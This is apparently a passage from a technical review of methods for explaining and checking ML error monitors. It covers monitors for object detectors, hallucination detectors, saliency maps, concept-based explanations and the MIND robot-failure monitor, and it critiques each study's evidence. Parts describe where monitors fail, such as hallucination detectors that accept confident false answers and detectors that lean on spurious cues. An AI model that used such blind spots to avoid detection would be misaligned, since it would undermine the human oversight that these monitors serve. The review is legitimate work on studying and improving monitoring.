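μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²).

It equals 1 when the conditions match the typical example and falls as they move away from it. Each group has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, predict this behaviour".

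Training on 6,127 images produced ten groups, and the rules linked two of them to unreliable detection. One centred on a very dark image of a city street on a clear night, and the other on a city street on an overcast day, with particular values for brightness, contrast and clearness. Salvi and colleagues used the groups to write a readable specification of when the car may rely on the detector.

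The rules are easy to understand but don't catch many errors. The monitor rejected 3.2% of the test images, all of which met the specification. The detector had missed an object in slightly more than half of the rejected images, compared with about 41% of all the test images, so the monitor had a lift of only 1.3 and a recall of about 4%. It caught none of the misses that Salvi and colleagues classed as hazardous, which were missed cars in the area ahead.

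Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety while rarely interrupting the system, and does so better than the alternatives they tested. Their results support only the claim about interruptions, and any monitor that rejects so few images would rarely interrupt the system. The comparison with other monitors is also questionable, because the results imply that the detector's error rate is between 40% and 47% depending on the monitor, when it should be the same for all of them.

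*Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI* (Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar monitor for a network that finds people in drone images. The researchers used 1,924 images of people on mostly grassy ground, taken from heights of 4 to 70 metres. For each image, they measured several properties and recorded whether the detector had performed well or badly. An algorithm then learned if-then rules linking the properties to performance. The monitor raises an alert when an image doesn't satisfy the rules for good performance.

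Narteni and colleagues report that the detector's precision and recall improved after the rules filtered out images associated with bad performance. How much this helps depends on how many images the rules remove. If recall counts only people in the remaining images, it can rise even though the system no longer searches the removed ones. In a search and rescue mission, someone would have to check those images by hand.

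Readable rules have an advantage over a reviewer's description because the rules are the monitor, so they show exactly which properties it uses. But they can't include a property that nobody measured, and a cue can be readable without being stable or case-specific.

### Descriptions written by models

Newer methods don't need a fixed list of properties because they use language models that can read images to propose descriptions. Truetsch and colleagues studied a two-step version. First, a model compares 20 images from each of two sets and proposes descriptions of how the sets differ, repeating this with new samples. A second model then scores how well every image in the full sets matches each description, and the descriptions that best separate the sets rank highest. *RadDiff* (2026) applies the same two steps to radiology images, also with 20 images per set. For a monitor, the two sets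 could be false rejections and correct acceptances.

Truetsch and colleagues tested their method on pairs of image sets with known differences. When the first model saw the images directly, the method's top suggestion was right for 56% to 73% of the pairs, depending on the type of data. Accuracy was stable when at least half of the images showed the difference but fell quickly below that, so a cue behind one rejection in twenty would be easy to miss.

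The tests also show why the second step matters. The researchers had a single model look at 100 images from each set and rank its own suggestions. When they shuffled the two sets completely, so that no real difference remained, the model still named the original difference in 35% of cases, probably because it could recognise the two kinds of image within the mixture. A fluent description of how rejected images differ from accepted ones is therefore not evidence of a difference until someone counts how often the described feature appears in each set. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes such a count for text. A language model checks each document for the proposed property and accepts the difference if the property's frequency differs between the sets by more than one percentage point. In a small sample, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

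*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for errors directly. It uses a language model to suggest conditions that might confuse an object detector, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and adds conditions that recur in descriptions of the images. Another model scores how strongly each object matches each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the match gets stronger. On a benchmark of error groups defined by experts, its precision among the top ten results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods. Because the main test uses the steepest rise in errors found in any stretch of the data, and a stretch can contain as few as five objects, some conditions may pass by luck. The conditions it keeps still need checking on fresh cases.

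### What the missed errors reveal

Most of these methods can describe missed errors as well as rejections. Missed errors are easy to neglect because nothing flags them when the monitor is in use, but they can show that it detects something narrower than its name suggests.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied hallucination detectors, which try to recognise when a language model's answer is false. They asked several models each short factual question in the SimpleQA test ten times and took the most common answer. They then measured how closely Wikipedia connects the people, places and organisations in the question with those in the answer, dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. They sorted the questions into five groups by this ratio.

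On two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detectors did worse as the ratio rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest ratio. The detectors included several measures of the model's uncertainty and a probe on its activations. In the groups with higher ratios, the models also rated their confidence in their answers higher and repeated the same answer more consistently.

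One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On Wikipedia, the term "computer scientist" has a ratio of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The model seems to have given the society it associates with computer scientists in general. An uncertainty-based monitor will tend to accept such an answer, because the model's uncertainty is low. Someone who read only the rejections would see many false answers and might conclude that the monitor detects falsehood, when it detects uncertainty.

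Questions with a high ratio may differ from the others in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained small models on invented biographies, in which a person's surname determined facts such as their birthplace with a probability the researchers could set. Detection became much worse as they raised this probability from 0 to 0.9. Since they changed only the strength of the link, this experiment shows more convincingly than the Wikipedia comparison that such associations make errors harder to detect. A link between the wording of a question and the fact it asked for also made most detectors worse.

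### From a pattern to the monitor's cue

Reading samples can suggest which cue a monitor uses and sometimes rule one out. If none of 60 random rejections contains a trigger word, that word can't explain most of them. But a property that is far more common among rejections may only accompany the real cue. Suppose every portable scan is grainy and no fixed scan is. The grain and the portable scanner then always appear together, so reading more scans won't show which of them the monitor responds to, if either.

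The difference matters because a software update could remove the grain without replacing the scanner. If a few fixed scans were grainy too, a reviewer could compare their rejection rate with that of clean fixed scans. But the grainy scans might share some other property that the reviewer can't see. A stronger test is to add grain to clean scans and run the monitor again, as described in "Changing the suspected cue while the correct verdict stays fixed".

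## Explaining a single rejection

Reviewing samples shows what many rejections have in common, but a radiologist with one rejected scan wants to know why the monitor rejected that scan. Several methods explain individual rejections. They differ in how much access to the monitor they need and in whether they give an estimate or a proof.

### Why a rejection needs its own explanation

Researchers designed most explanation methods to show why a classifier chose a particular class. The reasons for a rejection can be different, as a small example illustrates. A classifier has three features, a, b and c, each between 0 and 2, and computes

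g = 2a − b + 0.1c.

The classifier predicts the positive class if g is at least 0 and the negative class otherwise. Values near 0 mean the prediction is uncertain, so a monitor rejects every input for which g lies between −1 and 1. For an input with a = 1, b = 1.5 and c = 1, g is 2 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the classifier predicts the positive class and the monitor rejects the input.

The value of a is enough to explain the class, because g can't fall below 0 as long as a is 1, whatever b and c are. But the value of a doesn't explain the rejection, because if b were 0.5, g would be 1.6 and the monitor would accept. The monitor rejects this input because a and b nearly cancel out, so an explanation has to include both.

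*Getting a CLUE* (2020) uses a similar argument to motivate a method for networks that represent uncertainty about their own weights. When a network is uncertain, its prediction may well be wrong, so the paper recommends explaining the uncertainty instead. For text, *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (2022) explains both the prediction and the uncertainty with one ranking of the words. Words at the top support the predicted label, while words at the bottom count against it and lower the confidence. In the example above, b would be at the bottom.

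A ranking of single features can miss effects that arise only from combinations. One common measure of uncertainty, how much several models' predictions differ, involves products of the features' effects. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) therefore separates what each feature contributes alone from what features contribute jointly. In its tests, this gave more faithful explanations than applying standard methods directly to the uncertainty.

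The distinction matters less when the monitor is a separate error predictor, such as the second network that Totakura and Chakraborty trained. A rejection is then that network's own prediction, so ordinary explanation methods work if they are applied to the monitor and not to the base model.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, propose a method that works with any monitor, because it only requires running the monitor on new inputs:

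1. Sample many inputs close to the rejected one.
2. Run the monitor on each of them and record whether it rejects.
3. Fit a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree, to these verdicts.
4. Read the explanation from the tree. This can be the importance of each feature in the tree's decisions, or a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the input that would make the tree accept it.

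In the example, the smallest change that lifts the rejection is to raise a from 1 to 1.2, which brings g to 1. Lowering b by 0.4 would also work, but that is a larger change. Changing c can't lift the rejection, since even its maximum value only brings g to 0.7. The counterfactual therefore includes only a, although b is just as much a part of the reason.

The result also depends on how far the samples are from the original input. If each feature changes by at most 0.1, g never reaches 1, so the monitor rejects every sample and the tree has no accepted samples to compare them with. If the samples cover the full range of every feature, the tree describes the monitor's general behaviour and may be wrong about this input.

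Artelt and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of medical and chemical measurements, with three types of classifier. They first checked whether the tree also rejected the original input, because a tree that accepts the input can't explain why the monitor rejected it. In ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and classifier, the tree rejected the input at least 78% of the time. In the other two, both on a dataset of only 118 patients, it did so 50% and 31% of the time.

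In a second test, Artelt and colleagues created rejections with a known cause by adding random noise to 30% of the features and keeping the inputs that the monitor rejected only after this change. Depending on the dataset and classifier, feature importance identified between 18% and 58% of the noisy features, and counterfactuals between 4% and 50%. Some noisy features may not have affected the monitor's decision, so even a correct explanation could score below 100%. Artelt and colleagues also point out that short explanations are bound to miss some features. Still, a local model can reproduce a monitor's decisions without showing what caused them. For one classifier of breast cancer samples, the tree agreed with every rejection, but feature importance found only 18% of the noisy features.

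### Counterfactuals without a local model

For some classifiers, it is possible to calculate the smallest change directly. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, did this for classifiers that store a few typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and give each input the label of the nearest one. One of their rejection rules uses the certainty measure

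r(x) = (d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊),

where d₊ is the squared distance from the input to the nearest prototype and d₋ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If these are 4 and 6, r is 0.2. It is 0 when both prototypes are equally close, and the monitor rejects the input when r is below a threshold.

The counterfactual is the rejected input after the smallest total change that brings r to the threshold. The method finds it by solving a simpler problem for each prototype and keeping the best solution. Because the calculation uses the actual rejection rule, the changed input is certain to be accepted.

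Artelt and colleagues repeated the noise test with three rejection rules. On a dataset of wines with 13 chemical measurements, they obtained these averages, with the number of changed features measured on ordinary rejections:

| Rejection rule | Features changed | Noisy features found |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance to prototypes | 5.7 | 100% |
| Distance to the class boundary | 2.8 | 72% |
| Highest class probability | 12.7 | 100% |

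The 100% in the last row means little, because a counterfactual that changes nearly every feature will include nearly every noisy one. For comparison, the researchers also used the nearest accepted training example as the counterfactual, which changed all 13 features and so included all the noisy ones too. Relative distance gave a more impressive result, finding all the noisy features while changing fewer than half of the features.

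Counterfactuals can also miss spurious signals. If the monitor would have accepted a sharper scan, the scanner may still have contributed to the rejection. *Even if* (2022) uses semifactuals, which describe changes that would not lift the rejection, for example "the monitor would have rejected this scan even if it had come from a fixed machine". This is closer to what a reviewer needs, but each semifactual covers only one set of changes.

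### Proving which features a rejection needs

An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the verdict whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate such explanations for rejections by linear classifiers. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) shows how to find the smallest such explanation.

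In a linear model, it is enough to check the lowest and highest scores that the free features can produce. For the example input, with a = 1, b = 1.5 and c = 1, these are:

| Fixed features | Lowest g | Highest g | Rejection certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 4.2 | No |
| a | 0.0 | 2.2 | No |
| b | −1.5 | 2.7 | No |
| c | −1.9 | 4.1 | No |
| a and b | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| a and c | 0.1 | 2.1 | No |
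| b and c | −1.4 | 2.6 | No |

Fixing a and b keeps g between 0.5 and 0.7, so the monitor rejects the input whatever c is. No single feature and no other pair gives this guarantee. If c records which scanner took the image, the guarantee proves that the rejection did not rest on the scanner.

The proof applies only to this input. With a = 1, b = 1.1 and c = 0, g is 0.9 and the monitor rejects, but changing c to 2 raises g to 1.1 and the monitor accepts, so the scanner does affect the verdict for that input. The proof also covers only the direct effect of c. If a measures how grainy the image is, and the portable scanner produces grainier images, the scanner could still have influenced the rejection through a.

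A feature with a large weight can matter less to a particular decision than one with a smaller weight, as an example from Rocha Filho and colleagues shows. Two features, p and q, range from 0 to 1, and the score is −0.8p + 2q + 0.05. For an input with p = 0.0526 and q = 0.3, the score is positive. This value of p guarantees a positive score, since the score stays above 0 even if q is 0. Although q's weight is two and a half times as large in magnitude, its value doesn't guarantee a positive score, because with p = 1 the score would be −0.15.

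Their algorithm starts with all features fixed and goes through them one by one. It frees a feature if the verdict remains certain without it and otherwise keeps it fixed. The final set of fixed features contains nothing redundant, but it can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the features.

One of their own examples illustrates this. For a rejected patient in a dataset of spinal measurements, the algorithm left the third feature out of the explanation and kept the fourth, even though the third had a larger weight. The reverse would also have worked, based on the published numbers. The patient's score was 0.583, and the monitor rejected scores between −0.333 and 0.840. Varying the third feature alone can raise the score to at most 0.822, and varying the fourth alone to at most 0.648, but varying both can raise it to 0.887. Either feature can therefore be left out, but not both.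 A feature is irrelevant to a rejection only if it appears in no possible abductive explanation, as with c in the example above.

Fernandes and Rocha choose all the features in one step. Their method looks for the smallest set that keeps the highest possible score below the upper limit and the lowest possible score above the lower limit. Explaining a class requires only one of these limits, which probably explains why rejections needed more features than classifications on seven of their ten datasets. On a dataset about forest cover, for example, rejections needed 43.6 of the 54 features on average, and classifications 20.1. (On a heart disease dataset, the supposedly smallest explanations of rejections were slightly larger on average than those of an older method, 6.84 features against 6.61. This should be impossible if both methods explained the same cases under the same limits.)

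Such long explanations are hard for a person to use. For one rejected image of a handwritten digit, even the smallest explanation contained 417 of 784 pixels. But in a search for spurious signals, the features that a rejection doesn't need are often more interesting, and a long explanation can still show that the scanner is one of them. An explanation is uninformative only when it includes every feature, as in a diabetes dataset where each rejection needed all eight.

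### Short rules or guarantees

Both teams compared their methods with Anchors, a widely used program that explains a verdict with a short if-then rule. Anchors tests possible rules on sampled inputs and looks for one that gives the same verdict at least 95% of the time. It has no special treatment for rejections, so the researchers had it treat "rejected" as a third class.

Rocha Filho and colleagues found that their method was up to 286 times faster than Anchors, on a dataset with 60 features where it took 0.86 seconds per explanation on average and Anchors took 246. Their method's explanations were up to 43% smaller in some cases and larger in others. In Fernandes and Rocha's tests, Anchors usually gave much shorter explanations. On a spam dataset with 57 features, its rules for rejected emails used 2.2 features on average, compared with 44 for the guaranteed explanations.

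A short rule that is right 95% of the time could be more useful to a reviewer than a list of 44 features. Fernandes and Rocha did not measure how often the rules failed, so their comparison doesn't show how much accuracy Anchors loses by keeping its rules short. For the rejected digits in their comparison, Anchors returned rules with no conditions, which are useless because they would apply to every image. Even a good rule can't prove that a feature is irrelevant, because the scanner might matter only in the cases where the rule fails.

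So far, these guarantees cover only simple models. Fernandes and Rocha note that exact calculations become impractical for deep networks with many inputs. A linear probe on a network's activations is simple enough, and it is easier than the example above because it has only one threshold. But its features are activations, so the proof would list numbered units in a layer instead of scanners or trigger words. For deep networks, Fernandes and Rocha suggest approximating the network near one input with a linear model and explaining that model. The guarantee would then apply only to the approximation, which may not match the network any better than the decision trees of Artelt and colleagues matched their monitors.

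### Heat maps and what the model learned

For deep networks that process images, the most familiar explanation is a heat map, which colours each pixel according to its estimated importance for the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. If the heat map for a rejected scan highlights the lungs, it seems to show that the monitor responded to something medically relevant.

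Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels and on shuffled ones. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps even when the weights were random. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

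*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed on specially designed tasks with several objects in each image. Failing on one dataset therefore doesn't show that a method is unreliable on others. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, since it can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

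*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations can reveal a cue that nobody suspects. The researchers trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and checked that the prediction switched to the associated class more than 85% of the time. In the normal networks used for comparison, this happened less than 10% of the time.

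When the tag was present, the heat maps highlighted it both for the networks that relied on it and for the normal networks. On dog photographs, the researchers measured how closely gradient maps matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The match was 0.71 for the networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur. If a reviewer looks only at images without the tag, no heat map can highlight it.

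The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier. For networks that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heat maps. The maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the faulty networks, and the median stayed at 3 even when participants were warned that there might be spurious cues. It fell to 2 only when participants received both that warning and explanations based on named concepts.

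*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a negative conclusion. It proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unknown spurious cues and argues that some may be effective. But newer evidence on heat maps is discouraging. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helped to identify dogs. In the second, it appeared on half of the images of each animal, so it didn't help. In the third, the training images had no watermark.

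The networks trained under the first condition clearly relied on the watermark, because their AUROC for telling dogs from cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. Under all three conditions, and with all five heat map methods that Clark and colleagues tested, the watermark's area received roughly twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present. If heat maps showed what a network had learned, the area should have received much more importance in the networks trained under the first condition than in the others. In fact, it received the most in the networks trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether it had helped to identify dogs during training explained only 2% to 3%.

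These studies examined classifiers, but an error predictor that takes images as input is the same kind of network. A heat map of a rejected scan might therefore highlight a bright marker in the corner only because the marker stands out. It could just as easily highlight a conspicuous abnormality in the lungs that didn't affect the decision. This would make the rejection look better justified than it was.

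Comparing many images could make heat maps more useful. The watermark consistently received more importance when it was informative, but the difference was far too small to notice in a single image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises the usual practice of examining heat maps one by one. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance across a whole dataset and tests whether the rankings differ between models. For a monitor, this would mean training a second version on data in which the suspected cue doesn't indicate errors. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, instead trace a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this exposed patch-based shortcuts that ordinary heat maps had missed.

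## Describing a monitor through concepts a person can name

A heat map can show which part of a scan seems to matter, but a highlighted patch of lung could matter because of its graininess, brightness or shape. Researchers use concept-based methods to try to identify which property matters. They look inside the network for a number that rises with graininess, for example, and then measure how well such numbers explain the monitor's decisions.

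### Concept directions

One can treat the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Concept methods rest on the assumption that a property such as grain corresponds to a direction in that space. If h is the list of activations and c is a direction of length 1, the concept score is

h · c = h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + …

With two units, activations of (3, 4) have a score of 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 0 on the direction (0.8, −0.6). Two concepts can therefore use the same units and still have separate scores.

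Researchers with labelled examples can train a probe to separate grainy scans from clean ones and use its weights as the direction for graininess. Without labels, they can have an algorithm learn a set of directions, then name each one after what its highest-scoring examples have in common. These names are guesses, with the same pitfalls as reading samples by hand.

### Rebuilding a detector from concept scores

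Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, tested whether a small set of concepts can account for a detector's behaviour. Their base model recognised 50 kinds of animal with 92% accuracy, and they paired it with five detectors of unfamiliar images. The method has four steps:

1. Cut the classifier at a late layer and calculate each image's scores on 100 learned concepts.
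2. Train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from those scores alone.
3. Run the rest of the classifier, and the detector, on the rebuilt activations.
4. Compare the detector's performance with its original performance.

The result of the comparison is the detection completeness:

completeness = (AUROC with concepts only − 0.5) / (AUROC with full activations − 0.5).

Subtracting 0.5 from each AUROC removes what guessing would achieve. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 with its full activations and 0.80 with the rebuilt ones, completeness is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Here, AUROC measures how well the detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The same formula would work for an error monitor, with AUROC measuring how well it separates errors from correct cases.

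Choi and colleagues first used concepts that an earlier method had learned for the classifier alone. The rebuilt classifier kept nearly all its accuracy; its completeness, calculated from accuracy instead of AUROC, was 0.98 to 0.99. But detection completeness was only 0.67 to 0.77 when the unfamiliar images were photographs of places, and 0.56 to 0.62 when they were textures. When they learned concepts for the classifier and the detector together, detection completeness rose to between 0.94 and 0.97 on both.

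The gap was large even for plain softmax confidence (0.77 against 0.96 on places), although that detector uses only the classifier's output. The likely reason is that accuracy depends only on which class comes first. Rebuilt activations can leave "dolphin" in first place while lowering its probability from 0.95 to 0.6, which may be enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection. An explanation of a base model therefore can't simply double as an explanation of its monitor. (Some of the improvement may come from having more concepts. In one comparison, removing near-duplicates left 44 of the classifier's concepts but all 100 of the new ones.)

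Completeness compares overall performance, so two detectors with the same AUROC could still reject different images. To keep individual verdicts similar, Choi and colleagues also penalised differences between each image's original and rebuilt scores during training. The two sets of scores then had similar distributions, but the researchers did not report how often the verdicts agreed. Completeness also doesn't distinguish good cues from bad ones. If a scan monitor relied on the scanner, and one of the concepts was that scanner's grain, completeness could be close to 1.

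### Which concepts matter

A set of concepts can be complete and still be useless to a person if rejected and accepted images have similar scores on each concept. Choi and colleagues therefore also measured concept separability, which compares the distance between the average scores of rejected and accepted images with the spread inside each group. For a single concept, it is proportional to

(mean score of rejected − mean score of accepted)² / variance within the groups.

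If the means are 0.2 and 0.8, the ratio is 9 when the variance is 0.04 but only 1 when it is 0.36. Training for separability made the groups easier to tell apart, but too much of it made the image patches closest to each concept less alike. As a result, fewer patches were good enough to show as examples, and the concepts became harder to name.

To rank the concepts, the researchers adapted the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among contributors. A concept's importance is the average amount it adds to completeness when it joins each possible group of other concepts. Suppose completeness is 0.5 with skin texture alone, 0.3 with sea surface alone and 0.9 with both. Skin texture adds 0.5 on its own and 0.6 when it joins sea surface, so its importance is 0.55. Sea surface adds 0.3 on its own and 0.4 when it joins skin texture, so its importance is 0.35, and the two values add up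 to the joint completeness of 0.9.

In the main example, the classifier had labelled every image "dolphin". The researchers described the two concepts most important to the detector's verdicts as "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". The detector accepted images whose concept scores were close to the average for familiar dolphin pictures and rejected images whose scores were far from it.

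Choi and colleagues suggest that a user can check whether such concepts agree with human intuition. Skin clearly does, but the sea is only where people usually photograph dolphins, so the detector might reject a dolphin in an indoor pool that the classifier recognises correctly. The sea is a meaningful basis for rejection only if the classifier makes more mistakes on dolphins without waves around them. The example doesn't show whether it does, but the explanation is useful because it raises the question.

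Whether a rejection counts as correct can depend on the choice of target. In another example, the detector rejected a photograph of a horse that the classifier had labelled "collie". This counted as a mistake by the detector because horses were among the familiar classes, but the same rejection would be correct for an error monitor. Choi and colleagues found that mistakes by the classifier were the most common source of the detector's apparent failures. They did not test whether the explanations help people judge a detector.

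### MIND, a robot monitor with named inputs

Choi and colleagues explained existing detectors. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a new monitor whose inputs all have names. Their method, MIND, monitors a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and represents any list of activations as a sum of a few of them. For one policy, OpenVLA, the autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which about 40 to 50 were active at a time.

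Before examining any feature, Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of concepts. Some describe the state of the scene, such as "the bowl is grasped", and others describe the coming action, such as "the gripper closes next". A feature gets a name only if it meets three requirements:

- Precision: the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active.
- Recall: the feature is active at least 5% of the time when the concept is true.
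- Frequency: the feature is active at least 50 times.

If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. The researchers then checked each name on new episodes, which are attempts at a task that weren't used to choose the name. The name had to meet the same limits, with the feature active in at least five episodes and no more than half of its activity in any one. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included different starting arrangements and a task that no part of the method had used.

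Four controls tested whether the rule assigns names too easily: single neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained copy of OpenVLA. None produced a name that held on new episodes. At new starting arrangements, at least 28 of the trained features' names still held on every set of tasks.

The controls were less reassuring in one part of another policy, π0.5, running on a physical robot. For concepts that applied to every position of the coming action, such as an open hand, 3,231 random directions passed the rule in one task, compared with 61 features. A single strong signal for the hand command dominated that part of the network, so almost any direction picked it up. Without the controls, these names would have looked like thousands of discoveries. Ahmed and colleagues counted them separately.

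### Forcing a feature on

A feature can be active whenever the arm is about to move up and still have no influence on the movement. To test for influence, Ahmed and colleagues forced single features to 1.5 times their highest recorded value at every step while the simulated robot ran. For 12 of 14 movements on OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Forcing other features, or a random direction, never raised it by more than eight percentage points.

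On π0.5 the effect was reversed. Forcing on a feature named for +x movement reduced the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%, whereas the share was 48% when the researchers forced on random features. They found that even directions from probes trained on labelled movements pointed against the change that would cause the movement. They conclude that the name is correct and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions. That is reasonable if the name describes when the feature is active, but anyone who took it to describe the feature's effect would have predicted the opposite result.

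The test also covers only movements. Nobody artificially activated the feature "the bowl is grasped" to see what the policy would do. The test examines how the policy uses a feature, but someone reviewing the monitor's rejections needs to know how the monitor uses it.

### Splitting the alarm score

The second question is easy to answer for MIND's basic monitor, because its score is a weighted sum. At each step, it records five numbers for every named feature: whether the feature is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it recently switched on or off. If zⱼ is one of these numbers, z̄ⱼ is its average in successful episodes and wⱼ is its weight, then

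score − average successful score = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ).

Each term is the exact contribution of one number. An invented alarm with three numbers illustrates the calculation:

| Recorded number | Weight | Usual value | Current value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gripper closes next", recent activity | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +1.0 |
| "Bowl is grasped", recent activity | −3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| "Arm moves down next", switching | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

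The score is 2.6 above normal, mostly because the features for a grasped bowl have stayed off. A person could take this to mean that the gripper keeps trying to close but isn't holding anything.

Real alarms are less clear-cut. In one that Ahmed and colleagues describe, the largest share of the evidence, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive in this one, which shows little more than that something was unusual. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% and a forward movement for 13%. The ranking was fairly stable, though. When they refitted the monitor on resampled data, the top concept of a typical alarm stayed among the three largest in at least 90% of the refits.

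The exact split applies only to the weighted sum. Some of MIND's best results came from other versions, including the decision trees that produced its result on π0.5 in simulation.

### How well the named monitor works

For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues trained a monitor on the policy's raw activations. These are the AUROCs, with the share of successful episodes that set off a false alarm in brackets:

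| Policy and tasks | Raw activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

In simulation, restricting the monitor to named features barely hurt its performance. For π0.5 it halved the false alarm rate, but the test had only 88 successful episodes, so this means about three false alarms instead of five. The restricted monitor also caught slightly more failures than the unrestricted one (99% against 95%) and typically raised the alarm 10 steps after a failure began, compared with 25.

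On the physical robot, the AUROCs in the table were too uncertain to show that either monitor did better than guessing. The best of several versions specified in advance reached 0.84 on the stove task, where it caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. The researchers attribute the weak results to the operator stopping failing attempts after about two seconds. Only 9% to 14% of the frames in failed attempts came after the failure had begun, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA. If they are right, the monitor mainly recognises failures already under way.

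The explanations were less successful than the alarms. A language model turned each alarm's record into a short note, and the note gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A mechanical rule that used the same record was right in 16. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that separate one type of failure from another.

### Early alarms: foresight or something in the scene

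The timing of alarms is also evidence of what a monitor responds to. If it responds to the failure itself, most of its alarms should come after the failure begins. On the Spatial and Object tasks, 29% to 38% of the raw-activation monitor's alarms came before that point, compared with 7% to 21% for a version of MIND that combined three scores. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that MIND responds to the failure and not to early differences between episodes.

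The conclusion depends on how the start of a failure is defined. A failure was taken to begin the last time the robot dropped the object or at a deadline, whichever came first. The deadline was the step by which 90% of successful attempts had reached the first stage that the failed attempt never reached. If the robot starts towards the wrong bowl at step 30 and the deadline is step 70, an alarm at step 40 counts as early even though the attempt is already going wrong. The raw-activation monitor's early alarms could therefore include some of its best ones. The sample is also small, and with 20 failures the difference between 35% and 15% is four alarms.

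An alarm can also come early because the monitor responds to a task or scene in which the policy often fails. Such a cue is predictive but may not be case-specific. If it isn't, it would also set off alarms in successful attempts at the same task. The raw-activation monitor had few false alarms on these tasks (2% and 7%), which suggests that it doesn't rely on a cue that marks whole tasks. It could still respond to the exact arrangement of the objects, which could be a good basis for an alarm if, for instance, the bowl is almost out of the arm's reach.

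Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, also predicted OpenVLA's failures from its features, but they measured how early an alarm came by comparing it with an estimated point of no return. To find this point, they restored saved states of the simulation and let the policy continue from each one four times with some randomness. The point of no return is the first tested state after which almost no continuation succeeds. An alarm before it comes while the attempt can still succeed, so the monitor can't merely be detecting that success is no longer possible.

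| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with an alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

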